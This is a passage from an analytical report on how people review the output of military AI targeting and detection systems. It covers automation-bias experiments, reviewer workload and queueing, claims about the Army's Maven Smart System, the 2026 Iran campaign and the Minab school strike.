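The trial counts confirm this. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and four-ninths of those rounds included AI advice, there would be 1,560 trials with advice, close to the study's 1,592. The lower percentages therefore include trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. The adjusted estimates come from 870 trials, all with wrong advice. Adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores changed the estimates very little.

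The higher figures better show how often people follow the software when it is wrong. The cadets did so about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent respectively, don't overlap.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues report 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that the groups were equally averse to algorithms. These percentages are again shares of all the advice, right and wrong. If half the advice was right, the figures imply that cadets rejected 229 of about 258 correct recommendations, or 89 percent, and the public 90 percent. Such extreme rates make sense only if the count includes people who agreed with the AI from the start and kept their correct first answer.

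Practice scores give a rough idea of the real rates. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent, which is close to chance. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, the cadets received correct advice that contradicted their answer in about 59 trials and kept their wrong answer in half of them. The public kept a wrong answer in about four-fifths of such trials. On this estimate, the cadets were better than the public at both taking good advice and refusing bad advice. But the test rounds were harder than practice, so the true gap could be smaller.

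The public's low scores also make its errors more forgivable, since someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing". The gap remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

How the adviser was described influenced the cadets more than whether it was an AI or a person. They switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested. That description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Cadets tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public tended to agree.

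These results are encouraging for the Army, but they support only a limited conclusion. The cadets are students, and a 12-minute survey is very different from the sixth hour of a night shift. The cadets made 20 errors in total. The public took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after millions of people had seen chatbots make mistakes confidently. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of AI. Their argument addresses people's ability to do the task, but the experiment measures their willingness to doubt the adviser.

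The design also leaves out errors of omission. Respondents were always shown an aircraft, and they could not revise their answer when they received no advice. An analyst who reviews detections, by contrast, gets no prompt to make a decision about the 300 missed vehicles.

### When the software is nearly always right

Better software can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds checking each detection at 99 percent precision sees a false one only about every 17 minutes and is right to accept the others.

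Fewer mistakes can get through overall even when the reviewer is more biased, if the detector is more accurate. Suppose one detector is wrong in 20 percent of its detections and the reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors. The reviewer then misses four errors in every 100 detections. If a better detector is wrong in 1 percent of its detections and a complacent reviewer catches 30 percent of those errors, the reviewer misses fewer than one in every 100 detections. The second arrangement is safer, even though the reviewer contributes much less.

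A vigilant reviewer can even worsen the results of very accurate software. If the software made 10,000 detections and 9,900 were correct, a reviewer with the sonar operators' rates would remove 73 of the 100 false ones but also reject 2,178 real objects, about 30 for every false one removed. A reviewer who knew the software was this accurate would probably accept more detections, as the Israeli analysts did, which would keep many of the real objects but let more false ones through.

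*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, reports a similar pattern, in which people and AI together tend to do worse than the AI alone on tasks that call for a judgment or decision. Human review can still be worthwhile if one kind of error is far more harmful than the other. A staff counting trucks should not discard 30 real ones to remove one false one, but a commander deciding whether to attack might accept that. The unit therefore has to tell reviewers which error to avoid, because they can't determine this from the detections alone.

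### Training

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI education made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, since neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Being a cadet did predict it, which could be due to the training or to the kind of person who applies to West Point.

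Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested training more directly in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They asked 32 US government intelligence analysts to sort real photographs from AI-generated ones. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson on the faults that image generators leave behind, and then judged another 40. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the result.

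The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 2.7 to 15.4 points). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by about 14 points. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier courses on artificial faces that raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5, so people had partly become more suspicious. These analysts became less suspicious of real images without getting worse at spotting fakes, which suggests that they got better at telling the two apart.

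But everyone attended the lesson, so practice on the first 40 images may explain some of the gain. The second test followed immediately, and nobody has shown how long the effect lasts. The experiment shows that brief training can sharpen visual judgment, but not that it reduces automation bias, because the analysts worked without machine advice.

The lesson's format may matter as much as its content. The lesson used 57 example images, whereas an earlier study that Kamali and colleagues cite found no significant improvement from a written checklist without examples. A unit that wants reviewers to catch a detector's mistakes should therefore train them on examples of those mistakes, mixed with correct detections that look similar.

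### Changing what the reviewer sees first

Another remedy is to have analysts say what is in an unlabeled image before they see the software's answer. This gives them a reason to look properly and leaves a record of what they thought before the software could influence them.

The aircraft experiments used this sequence, but they cannot show that it helps, because every participant answered first, leaving no group for comparison. Answering first also did not fully protect people from wrong advice, which the young public respondents still followed in 18 percent of the trials where it was given.

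Medical research indirectly supports changing the display. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants searched medical images for cancer with the help of software cues, and relied too heavily on cues that appeared automatically. Presenting the cues differently, in a "confirm" mode, led to fewer misses with no increase in false alarms. In a comparison across two experiments, participants missed 21 percent of cancers in this mode and 32 percent in an "interactive" mode.

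An independent first look takes time, which is scarce when there are many detections. Five extra seconds for each of the 5,695 detections in the earlier example would add about eight hours to a 16-hour job. A unit could limit the procedure to detections that may lead to an attack, plus a random sample of the rest. This limited procedure would still leave out vehicles that the software never marked, unless the sample also included unmarked tiles.

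### Showing the software's uncertainty

A system could also show reviewers how likely each detection is to be right. Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid information about a system's reliability, because the analysts in their experiment took it into account. They expect a separate confidence score for each object to work even better, because analysts would say yes more readily to the most likely targets and so gain hits without a matching rise in false alarms. Their experiment did not test this, since all the marks in a block carried the same stated reliability.

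A later laboratory experiment casts some doubt on the idea. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with the help of automatic cues. When high- and low-reliability cues appeared in random order, the stated reliability had no significant effect on speed or accuracy. Performance depended on whether each cue was right, and wrong cues did the most harm on difficult tasks. People may stop paying attention to reliability when it changes from one item to the next, as confidence scores do.

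The confidence scores also have to be accurate. In the West Point experiment, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, yet cadets followed it more. The US Air Force's overconfident experimental targeting model would likewise have led anyone who believed its scores to trust it too much. Displaying uncertainty is therefore useful only after someone has checked the scores against real outcomes, and a new season or type of camouflage can make that check out of date.

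Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The more effective designs made people check the output for themselves.

### Planting errors on purpose

A supervisor can insert known mistakes into the stream of detections and see whether reviewers catch them. This makes errors more common, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking. It also lets the supervisor measure each reviewer's performance, which isn't possible in ordinary work when nobody knows the right answers. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 60 and 86 percent. If the supervisor also plants correct detections, they can measure the hit rate and use it to calculate d′ and the criterion.

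There is no direct evidence here that planted errors make military reviewers better. The finding about variable automation suggests that they might, as does a luggage-screening study cited by Smith and colleagues, in which people detected threats more accurately when the software's false alarms were on objects that looked clearly different from real threats. But the research on easy mistakes suggests that they might not, because obvious errors can destroy trust in otherwise good software. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors are planted might prevent this, provided the unit identifies them at the end of the shift.

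The method could also test for errors of omission, which the West Point experiment left out. A supervisor would take an image with a known vehicle, delete the software's box and see whether the reviewer finds the vehicle anyway. The inserted targets in the sonar images show that such tests are practical to build. The main danger is that a planted launcher ends up on a live map or in the training data, so the system has to remove every planted item before anyone else can use it.

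### One person and one system

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who use opaque AI in medicine or war should initially think of themselves as being like dog handlers. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but can learn its habits, and remains responsible for what it does. For imagery, this would mean pairing one analyst with one model for a long time. The analyst might learn, for instance, that the model mistakes hay bales for trucks after rain.

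Wood also objects to treating trust as a single quantity. A model can find tanks but not do so reliably in all conditions, and even a reliable one may not account for nearby civilians. A handler could trust it for one purpose and distrust it for another, which fits the way detectors fail better than an overall trust rating does.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and Wood acknowledges that machines differ from animals in many ways. The little experimental evidence on repeated use comes from the sonar operators, whose cues worked the same way all day. The share of wrong cues they accepted did not clearly improve, going from 27 percent to 21 and then 23. A single day without sleep is a poor test of a partnership meant to last months. To learn a system's tendencies, operators also need to find out afterwards which of its detections were wrong.

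Retraining is a more serious obstacle. A dog's habits change slowly, but developers can replace a detection model overnight with a version that makes different mistakes, and units with GAMBLER can do so within days. The handler's experience would then apply to a model no longer in use. Before relying on the new version, the handler would need to run it on familiar images to see which old mistakes remain and which new ones have appeared.

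## How much one person can supervise

A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each detection can check 360 an hour. At 90 seconds each, which allows time to open an older image or data from a second sensor, the number falls to 40, and at ten minutes to six. How much one person can supervise therefore depends mostly on how long a proper check takes. Faster software adds detections to review without shortening each check.

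### Review as a queue

Detections waiting for a reviewer form a queue, like customers at a bank. The arrival rate is the number of detections that come in per hour, and the review time is the average number of seconds a person spends on each. Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' time that the work takes up:

utilisation = (arrival rate × review time) ÷ (number of reviewers × 3,600)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. If utilisation is above 100 percent, the backlog grows until detections arrive more slowly, more people join or someone discards some of the work.

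Waits become long well before that point. If detections arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for a single reviewer is:

average wait = review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

If one reviewer spends 90 seconds on each detection, the average wait is 90 seconds at 50 percent utilisation, six minutes at 80 percent and 28 minutes at 95 percent. If twenty reviewers share one queue, the average wait at 95 percent utilisation is a little over a minute, because each detection goes to whoever is free first. A unit that gives every analyst a separate sensor loses this advantage, although its analysts get to know their own area.

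Assuming random arrivals is also optimistic, since satellite images come in batches. If the 5,695 detections from the earlier example of a million tiles all arrived at once, 20 people each checking one every ten seconds would need 47 minutes to check them all.

### A thousand decisions an hour

US Army leaders hope to use the MSS to let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to Probasco. A decision here means either choosing a target or dismissing one. Whitworth repeated the goal in 2025. Neither of them says how many people would share the work, but the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell had about 20, which gives:

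20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 person-seconds per decision

Suppose a cell of 20 people receives 1,000 detections an hour. If two people must agree on each decision, each of them has 36 seconds. If one person makes each decision but takes 90 seconds, the cell clears only 800 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 1,600 detections are waiting, which would take the cell two hours to clear. A missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 80 kilometres in that time.

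Each decision would get 72 seconds only if all 20 people reviewed without a break. Some of them would instead be talking to firing units, checking no-strike lists or directing the team. If only ten people reviewed, each decision would get 36 seconds.

But a reviewer can dismiss an obvious false alarm, such as a rock, very quickly. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 detections are false alarms that take 20 seconds each to reject. Rejecting them would take 16,000 of the cell's 72,000 person-seconds, leaving 280 seconds for each of the other 200 detections. Whether the goal is reasonable or reckless depends on the mix of easy and hard detections, which the Army has not published.

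An overloaded cell may never show a backlog, because reviewers who see the queue growing can stop its growth by cutting their checks from 90 seconds to 72. A supervisor who watches only the length of the queue would miss the overload, so a unit needs to record review times too.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco writes that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in US military history.

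The study does not define performance. It gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, and cites no source for the comparison. It is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on observation of one development exercise. The corps was a partner in the project and shared data from the MSS, so someone may well have measured performance, but readers cannot check the results.

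Later accounts have repeated or strengthened the claim without adding evidence. Whitworth said that the corps could "match and even exceed" the older cell. A 2026 report by CSET, the research centre that published Probasco's study, says that 20 people did what had required 2,000, and cites only that study. Kahn and colleagues cite the study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately. That figure does not appear in the study and probably comes from dividing 2,000 people by 20.

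The comparison with 2,000 people may set one targeting cell against an entire headquarters. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the Combined Air Operations Center in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003, a possible source of the 2,000 figure. That headquarters ran a campaign of more than 41,000 sorties, including airspace control, refuelling, and search and rescue.

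Fast-moving targets were a small part of the headquarters' work. In 30 days it ran 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. It ran another 686 against "dynamic" targets, which were mobile or otherwise important, by redirecting aircraft already in the air. Together, these averaged 28 missions a day. Probably only a small fraction of the 1,966 people worked on them.

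The comparison also leaves out people on the MSS side. At least 21 companies helped to build the MSS, and Probasco's team saw their engineers working alongside soldiers during the exercise. Running a 20-person cell day and night would take at least 60 people in three shifts. The corps was also firing at practice targets, with no enemy trying to deceive it and no civilians living near the targets.

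Sensors had also improved, so some of the gain would have come without AI. The 2003 campaign had 3,200 hours of full-motion video in a month, about a tenth of what the Air Force was collecting by 2017.

The exercises did produce one clear measurement, the time the corps took to send a target to another unit. In late 2020, it took 743 minutes to pass the data on an inflatable tank from its own system to a Marine missile unit, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By August 2024, it could do this in under a minute. These times don't show how long anyone looked at the target.

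Other improvements have the same limit. Whitworth reported that the delay in running NGA Maven's models fell by 80 percent in a year, and that a new tool cut the time to write a request for satellite images from 60 minutes to five. Both changes get detections to the reviewer sooner, and the new tool probably also increases their number.

### The tempo of the war with Iran

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and used the MSS on a far larger scale than in any exercise. Officials published running totals of the targets struck:

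| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | over 1,250 | 625 |
| First 30 days | over 11,000 | 367 |
| All 38 days | over 13,000 | 342 |

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first total in a briefing transcribed in *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name). The second total is from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, the third is from Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), and the last is from the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026).

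The totals imply that strikes fell from about 1,000 on the first day to about 250 on the second. If targets had needed review on the day they were struck, a staff that was 85 percent busy on an average day would have had nearly two and a half times as much work as it could handle on the first day.

The pace of the strikes does not reveal how long reviewers spent on each target, because they mostly didn't need to do the reviews on the day of the attack. Caine said the opening attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets. Twenty people working eight hours a day could spend more than 14 person-hours on each of 1,000 targets over 90 days, but less than ten person-minutes on each if they reviewed them all in one day. The strike count would be the same in both cases. It also leaves out the targets that reviewers rejected, and the Pentagon has not said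 how many reviewers there were.

Dynamic targets, those that appeared during the fighting, are more informative. They made up about 4,000 of the 13,000, or 105 a day. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, described them as new targets that pilots receive in flight because of fresh intelligence, and said there had been 200 such strikes in a single night. Over a 12-hour night that is one every 3.6 minutes, at which rate 20 people working in parallel could spend 72 person-minutes on each. The pace alone therefore doesn't show whether the checks were careful.

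The totals also don't show how much of the speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the MSS, but gives no earlier figure. By the U.S. Air Force's count, the coalition struck 19,898 aim points in 30 days in 2003, about 660 a day. The two counts are not equivalent, because one target can have several aim points, and most of these were in close air support or in attacks on forces inside assigned "kill boxes". Even so, the 2003 count makes a tenfold increase hard to accept without a baseline. Strikes on dynamic and time-sensitive targets rose from 28 missions a day to 105 targets a day, or nearly fourfold.

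Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. Manson was more careful, telling Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". According to her account in GZERO Media, commanders still make the final call, but she is concerned that the process leading up to it moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a statement quoted by CSET that people would always decide what to shoot, while AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can make every final decision without having time to check the information behind it.

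### The dispute over Lavender and Gospel

The fiercest argument about review time has been over Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Lavender searches databases for people who may belong to armed groups, so it relies far more on records about individuals than on imagery.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked. By this account they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, although officers knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

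Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote and treat the controversy as outside their subject, so the footnote is weak evidence of what happened.

The length of the check and the accepted error level are also separate matters, and both accounts could be partly right. At the reported error rate of 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong before any reviewer opens a file, because somebody chose a threshold that lets them through. A reviewer who then confirms only that the target is a man will catch the women among those 100 and almost nobody else. Giving that reviewer ten minutes would not help much unless the extra time went into checking who the man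 was.

The threshold also determines the workload, because it sets the length of the list, and a longer list leaves the same staff less time for each name. If the army wanted each name examined independently, it needed to match the length of the list to the number of people who could do the examining.

### The Air Force's tests of human-machine teams

Once a detection has become a target, staff have to decide which aircraft and weapon to send. The US Air Force has been testing software for this work in a series of short experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The experiments show how the reviewer's workload changes when software also writes the plans, though they don't measure how well people check detections.

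The first experiment took place in Las Vegas in spring 2025 with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a fight, according to AFRL's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). With software written in about a week, teams made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's error rate was about the same as people's, Colonel Christopher Cannon told AFCEA.

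DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, tested software for matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews work without AI and built tools based on what they saw. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, which matches the gain Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

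Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said, for example, that the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. He blamed this partly on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to confirm the plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more positive, describing the software's accuracy as on par with people's. In one case it describes, 70 percent of the plans were valid, and a correction could have raised that share to over 90 percent.

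The 400-fold figure leaves out the time needed for that confirmation. If a person spends 96 seconds checking each of the ten plans, the checking takes 16 minutes, as long as a crew needed to write three plans by hand. The Air Force also reports that the software generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 90 seconds each, checking them all would take more than 150 hours. The crew would instead look at the top few for each problem, so the software's ranking would determine which plans a person saw.

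The results of DASH-3 were better. The software took under a minute to write plans that accounted for fuel, risk and routes, and 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force. Breaking Defense reported in January 2026 that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, had told the Air Force that his team had seen no hallucinations.

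The comparison favors the software because it sets the best tools, at 97 percent, against people in general, at 48 percent. The gap is still too wide to dismiss, and it changes what human review is for. A reviewer whose own plans fail about half the time may not be good at spotting the software's three bad plans in a hundred, particularly since automation bias tends to grow as software becomes more reliable. A narrow automatic test, such as whether the weapon's sensor can see through today's cloud, would probably catch more of Claude's example errors than a tired officer reading whole plans.

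### Ways to relieve the load

The 20-person cell that receives 1,000 detections an hour and needs 90 seconds for each has four options besides rushing. The table assumes the same mix of real and false detections as in the million-tile example at the medium threshold.

| Remedy | Change | Utilisation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 125% | backlog grows by 200 an hour |
| Higher threshold | 700 detections an hour reach reviewers | 88% | about 13 real objects an hour never appear |
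| Triage by consequence | 200 get two 90-second checks, 800 get one of 30 seconds | 83% | most detections get only a quick look |
| More reviewers | 30 people instead of 20 | 83% | ten more trained people on every shift |
| Slower tempo | 670 detections an hour | 84% | 330 fewer decisions an hour |

Raising the threshold is the quickest remedy, because it only requires changing a setting. It can also reduce the number of real objects missed. Without it, the cell leaves 200 detections an hour unreviewed, and if those are a random selection, they include about 25 real objects. Dropping the 300 lowest-scoring detections loses only about 13, since few low-scoring detections are real. This works only if the scores are still reliable in the current conditions.

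Under triage, reviewers spend the most time on detections where an error would do the most harm. A detection that could lead to an attack gets two independent checks, while one that adds a truck to a weekly count gets a 30-second check. But the software's own label usually decides which group a detection falls into, so a launcher mislabelled as a truck gets only the short check. Reviewers therefore need an easy way to move a detection into the slower group.

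More reviewers would preserve both the standard of checking and the pace. With 25 on duty, utilisation would be exactly 100 percent, which is still too high because reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet spell for the next burst. Thirty would give some slack. To keep 30 on duty day and night, the unit needs 126 people working five-day weeks, and they take months to train. Borrowing reviewers from a quieter headquarters is faster, but they won't know the area.

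Slowing down is the only remedy that needs no extra people and hides no detections, though a commander under pressure is likely to resist it. It suits planned targets best, because a strike on a factory can be delayed but a launcher that is about to fire needs an immediate decision. A commander can therefore postpone planned strikes when utilisation passes, say, 85 percent, and keep the reviewers free for mobile targets.

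## What real strikes show about human checks

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A planned strike on a building should be the easiest kind to check, because the building doesn't move and staff may have months to examine it.

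Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, lists the United States as the likely attacker. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to preset coordinates. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and Iran and Israel have none, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

### How many people died

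According to *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026), by the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw, state media first reported five deaths from the strike and later 85, before officials gave a figure of 108 that evening. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the Iranian authorities, and Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) gives one in between.

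| Who counted | Reported by | Date | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials | Hengaw | 28 February | 108 students |
| Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch | March | at least 175 |
| Amnesty International | Amnesty International | 16 March | 168 |
| Prosecutor of Minab, final count | Airwars | 9 April | 156 |
| Airwars | Airwars | 8 October | 157 to 168 |
| US government | Airwars | 8 October | none conceded |

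The later counts are more reliable because they are based on names and, in many cases, DNA tests. The prosecutor listed 156 people: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The two counts aren't fully independent, since Airwars worked through the prosecutor's list, but it found separate sources for 152 of the 156 people on it.

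In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) still repeated an older state media toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, 26 more than the prosecutor's final total. Someone had probably mistaken the earlier total of 168 dead for the number of children.

### From the database entry to the approval

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the campaign. An analyst who noticed a mistake might also have been unsure whom to tell.

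The school building had once been part of the naval base. One person told the Post that planners had listed it as a factory and that it was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot target in the area but did not know whether the missile had hit the school by mistake. These accounts suggest different errors. Either planners misidentified the building they targeted, or the missile hit a building they had not targeted. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the base, so the missile probably hit the point that planners had chosen.

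The entry may have been old because few people had reason to look at it. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

Meanwhile, commercial satellites photographed changes at the site. The dates below come from the Post, the New Arab and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

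| Date of image | What it shows |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound |
| 2015 to 2016 | A wall separates them, and the school has its own entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2022 | More walls, which cut off a clinic from the buildings around it |

The wall alone proves little, since a navy may well put a wall around its own factory. The football pitch and playground markings are much stronger evidence that the site was a school. Reuters also found the school's website, with years of photographs of its pupils, and its entry in a local business listing.

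According to Erfan, Bloomberg found that an analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The New Arab reports that CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but the findings never reached the database. These may be two descriptions of the same event. If either is right, an analyst or a tool had found the error years before the war, but the finding was not passed on to the main database.

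The staff then had a chance to correct the entry during planning. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officials, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks on targets chosen in advance. Military lawyers examine the target list, and human reviewers look at each target again in the final 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they send the target for a closer review, in which computer vision compares satellite images of the site over time. This order works poorly for old entries on the list, because the software that is good at finding changes runs only after a person has noticed one.

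It's unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison at Minab. Three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Approval normally comes from a three-star commander, but nobody has said publicly who approved this target.

No civilian harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm staff by about 90 percent and that the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. This matters because a lawyer who reads that a site is a factory judges whether a factory is a lawful target, while a civilian harm analyst would be more likely to ask who uses the building now.

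Five reviewers in a chain of checks may catch hardly more than one would if they all start from the same database entry, because their judgments aren't independent. If they were independent and each had an even chance of noticing the mistake, all five would miss it only 3 percent of the time.

### What officials have confirmed

Most of that chain comes from anonymous sources, and US officials have confirmed very little on the record. Defense Secretary Hegseth told a House committee on 30 April that the strike remained under investigation. On 19 May Admiral Cooper of Central Command told the same committee that the incident "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility and described the site as an active Guard base. President Trump had suggested that Iran fired the missile.

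Anonymous and official accounts of the preliminary inquiry differ widely. In an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), an unnamed official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Two other unnamed officials said the same in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Cooper testified that the inquiry's only outcome was to bring the matter to his attention, after which he ordered a fuller investigation under an outside organisation. He said in May that this investigation was nearly finished.

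Members of Congress have tried to get the results of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike. In June, senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon handed over the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports another demand in July. The House Armed Services Committee added a requirement to report on the investigation to its defence bill, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats.

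In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Airwars still listed the official position as "under investigation" in October, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

Some of the anonymous claims are better supported than others. The claim that the targeting data was out of date is very probably true, because several news organisations reported it from different sources and anyone can compare it with the commercial images. The claims about the 2019 note, the ignored alerts and what staff expected of the software each depend on one organisation's unnamed sources, and only the unreleased report or the system's own records could settle them.

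### Stale data or fast software

Albergotti blames the error on people. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, say that analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or failed to enter this information in the database. They also say the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets and much less for fixed sites already on its lists. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more images and documents than people can.

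The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had worked out the wrong location for the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation gives the software a larger role. Officials involved in the internal review blamed outdated intelligence and staff cuts, but also too much reliance on AI. The MSS had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. If so, they skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it.

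Erfan's headline has the Pentagon blaming AI, but the article lists overreliance as one of several causes, and the Pentagon has published no conclusion. None of these accounts describes a detection model labelling the school a factory. The software at issue stores, ranks and displays targets. It can still do harm, because an entry with exact coordinates and a high rank looks complete whether a person last checked it yesterday or ten years ago.

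The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them during campaign planning. But a former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, and the Post's sources did not know whether the school was one of them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change suggests that such a check was technically feasible and that the MSS had lacked it, but it isn't an admission of fault, since a company can improve a product that worked as designed.

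CNN's sources describe alerts that people ignored, while Bloomberg's describe staff waiting for a warning that never came. The accounts are hard to reconcile, but they could both be right if the alerts were general reminders that many entries were old and the staff expected something more specific, such as a notice that the building now had a playground. They could also both be right if the alerts were in a different program. The unit needs different rules if it overrode warnings, but different software if it never received them.

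The system's logs and the entry's history could decide most of this:

| Evidence | Would point to people and stale data | Would point to fast software |
|---|---|---|
| History of the entry | Planners had approved the site long before it entered Maven | Maven proposed the site or raised its rank shortly before the war |
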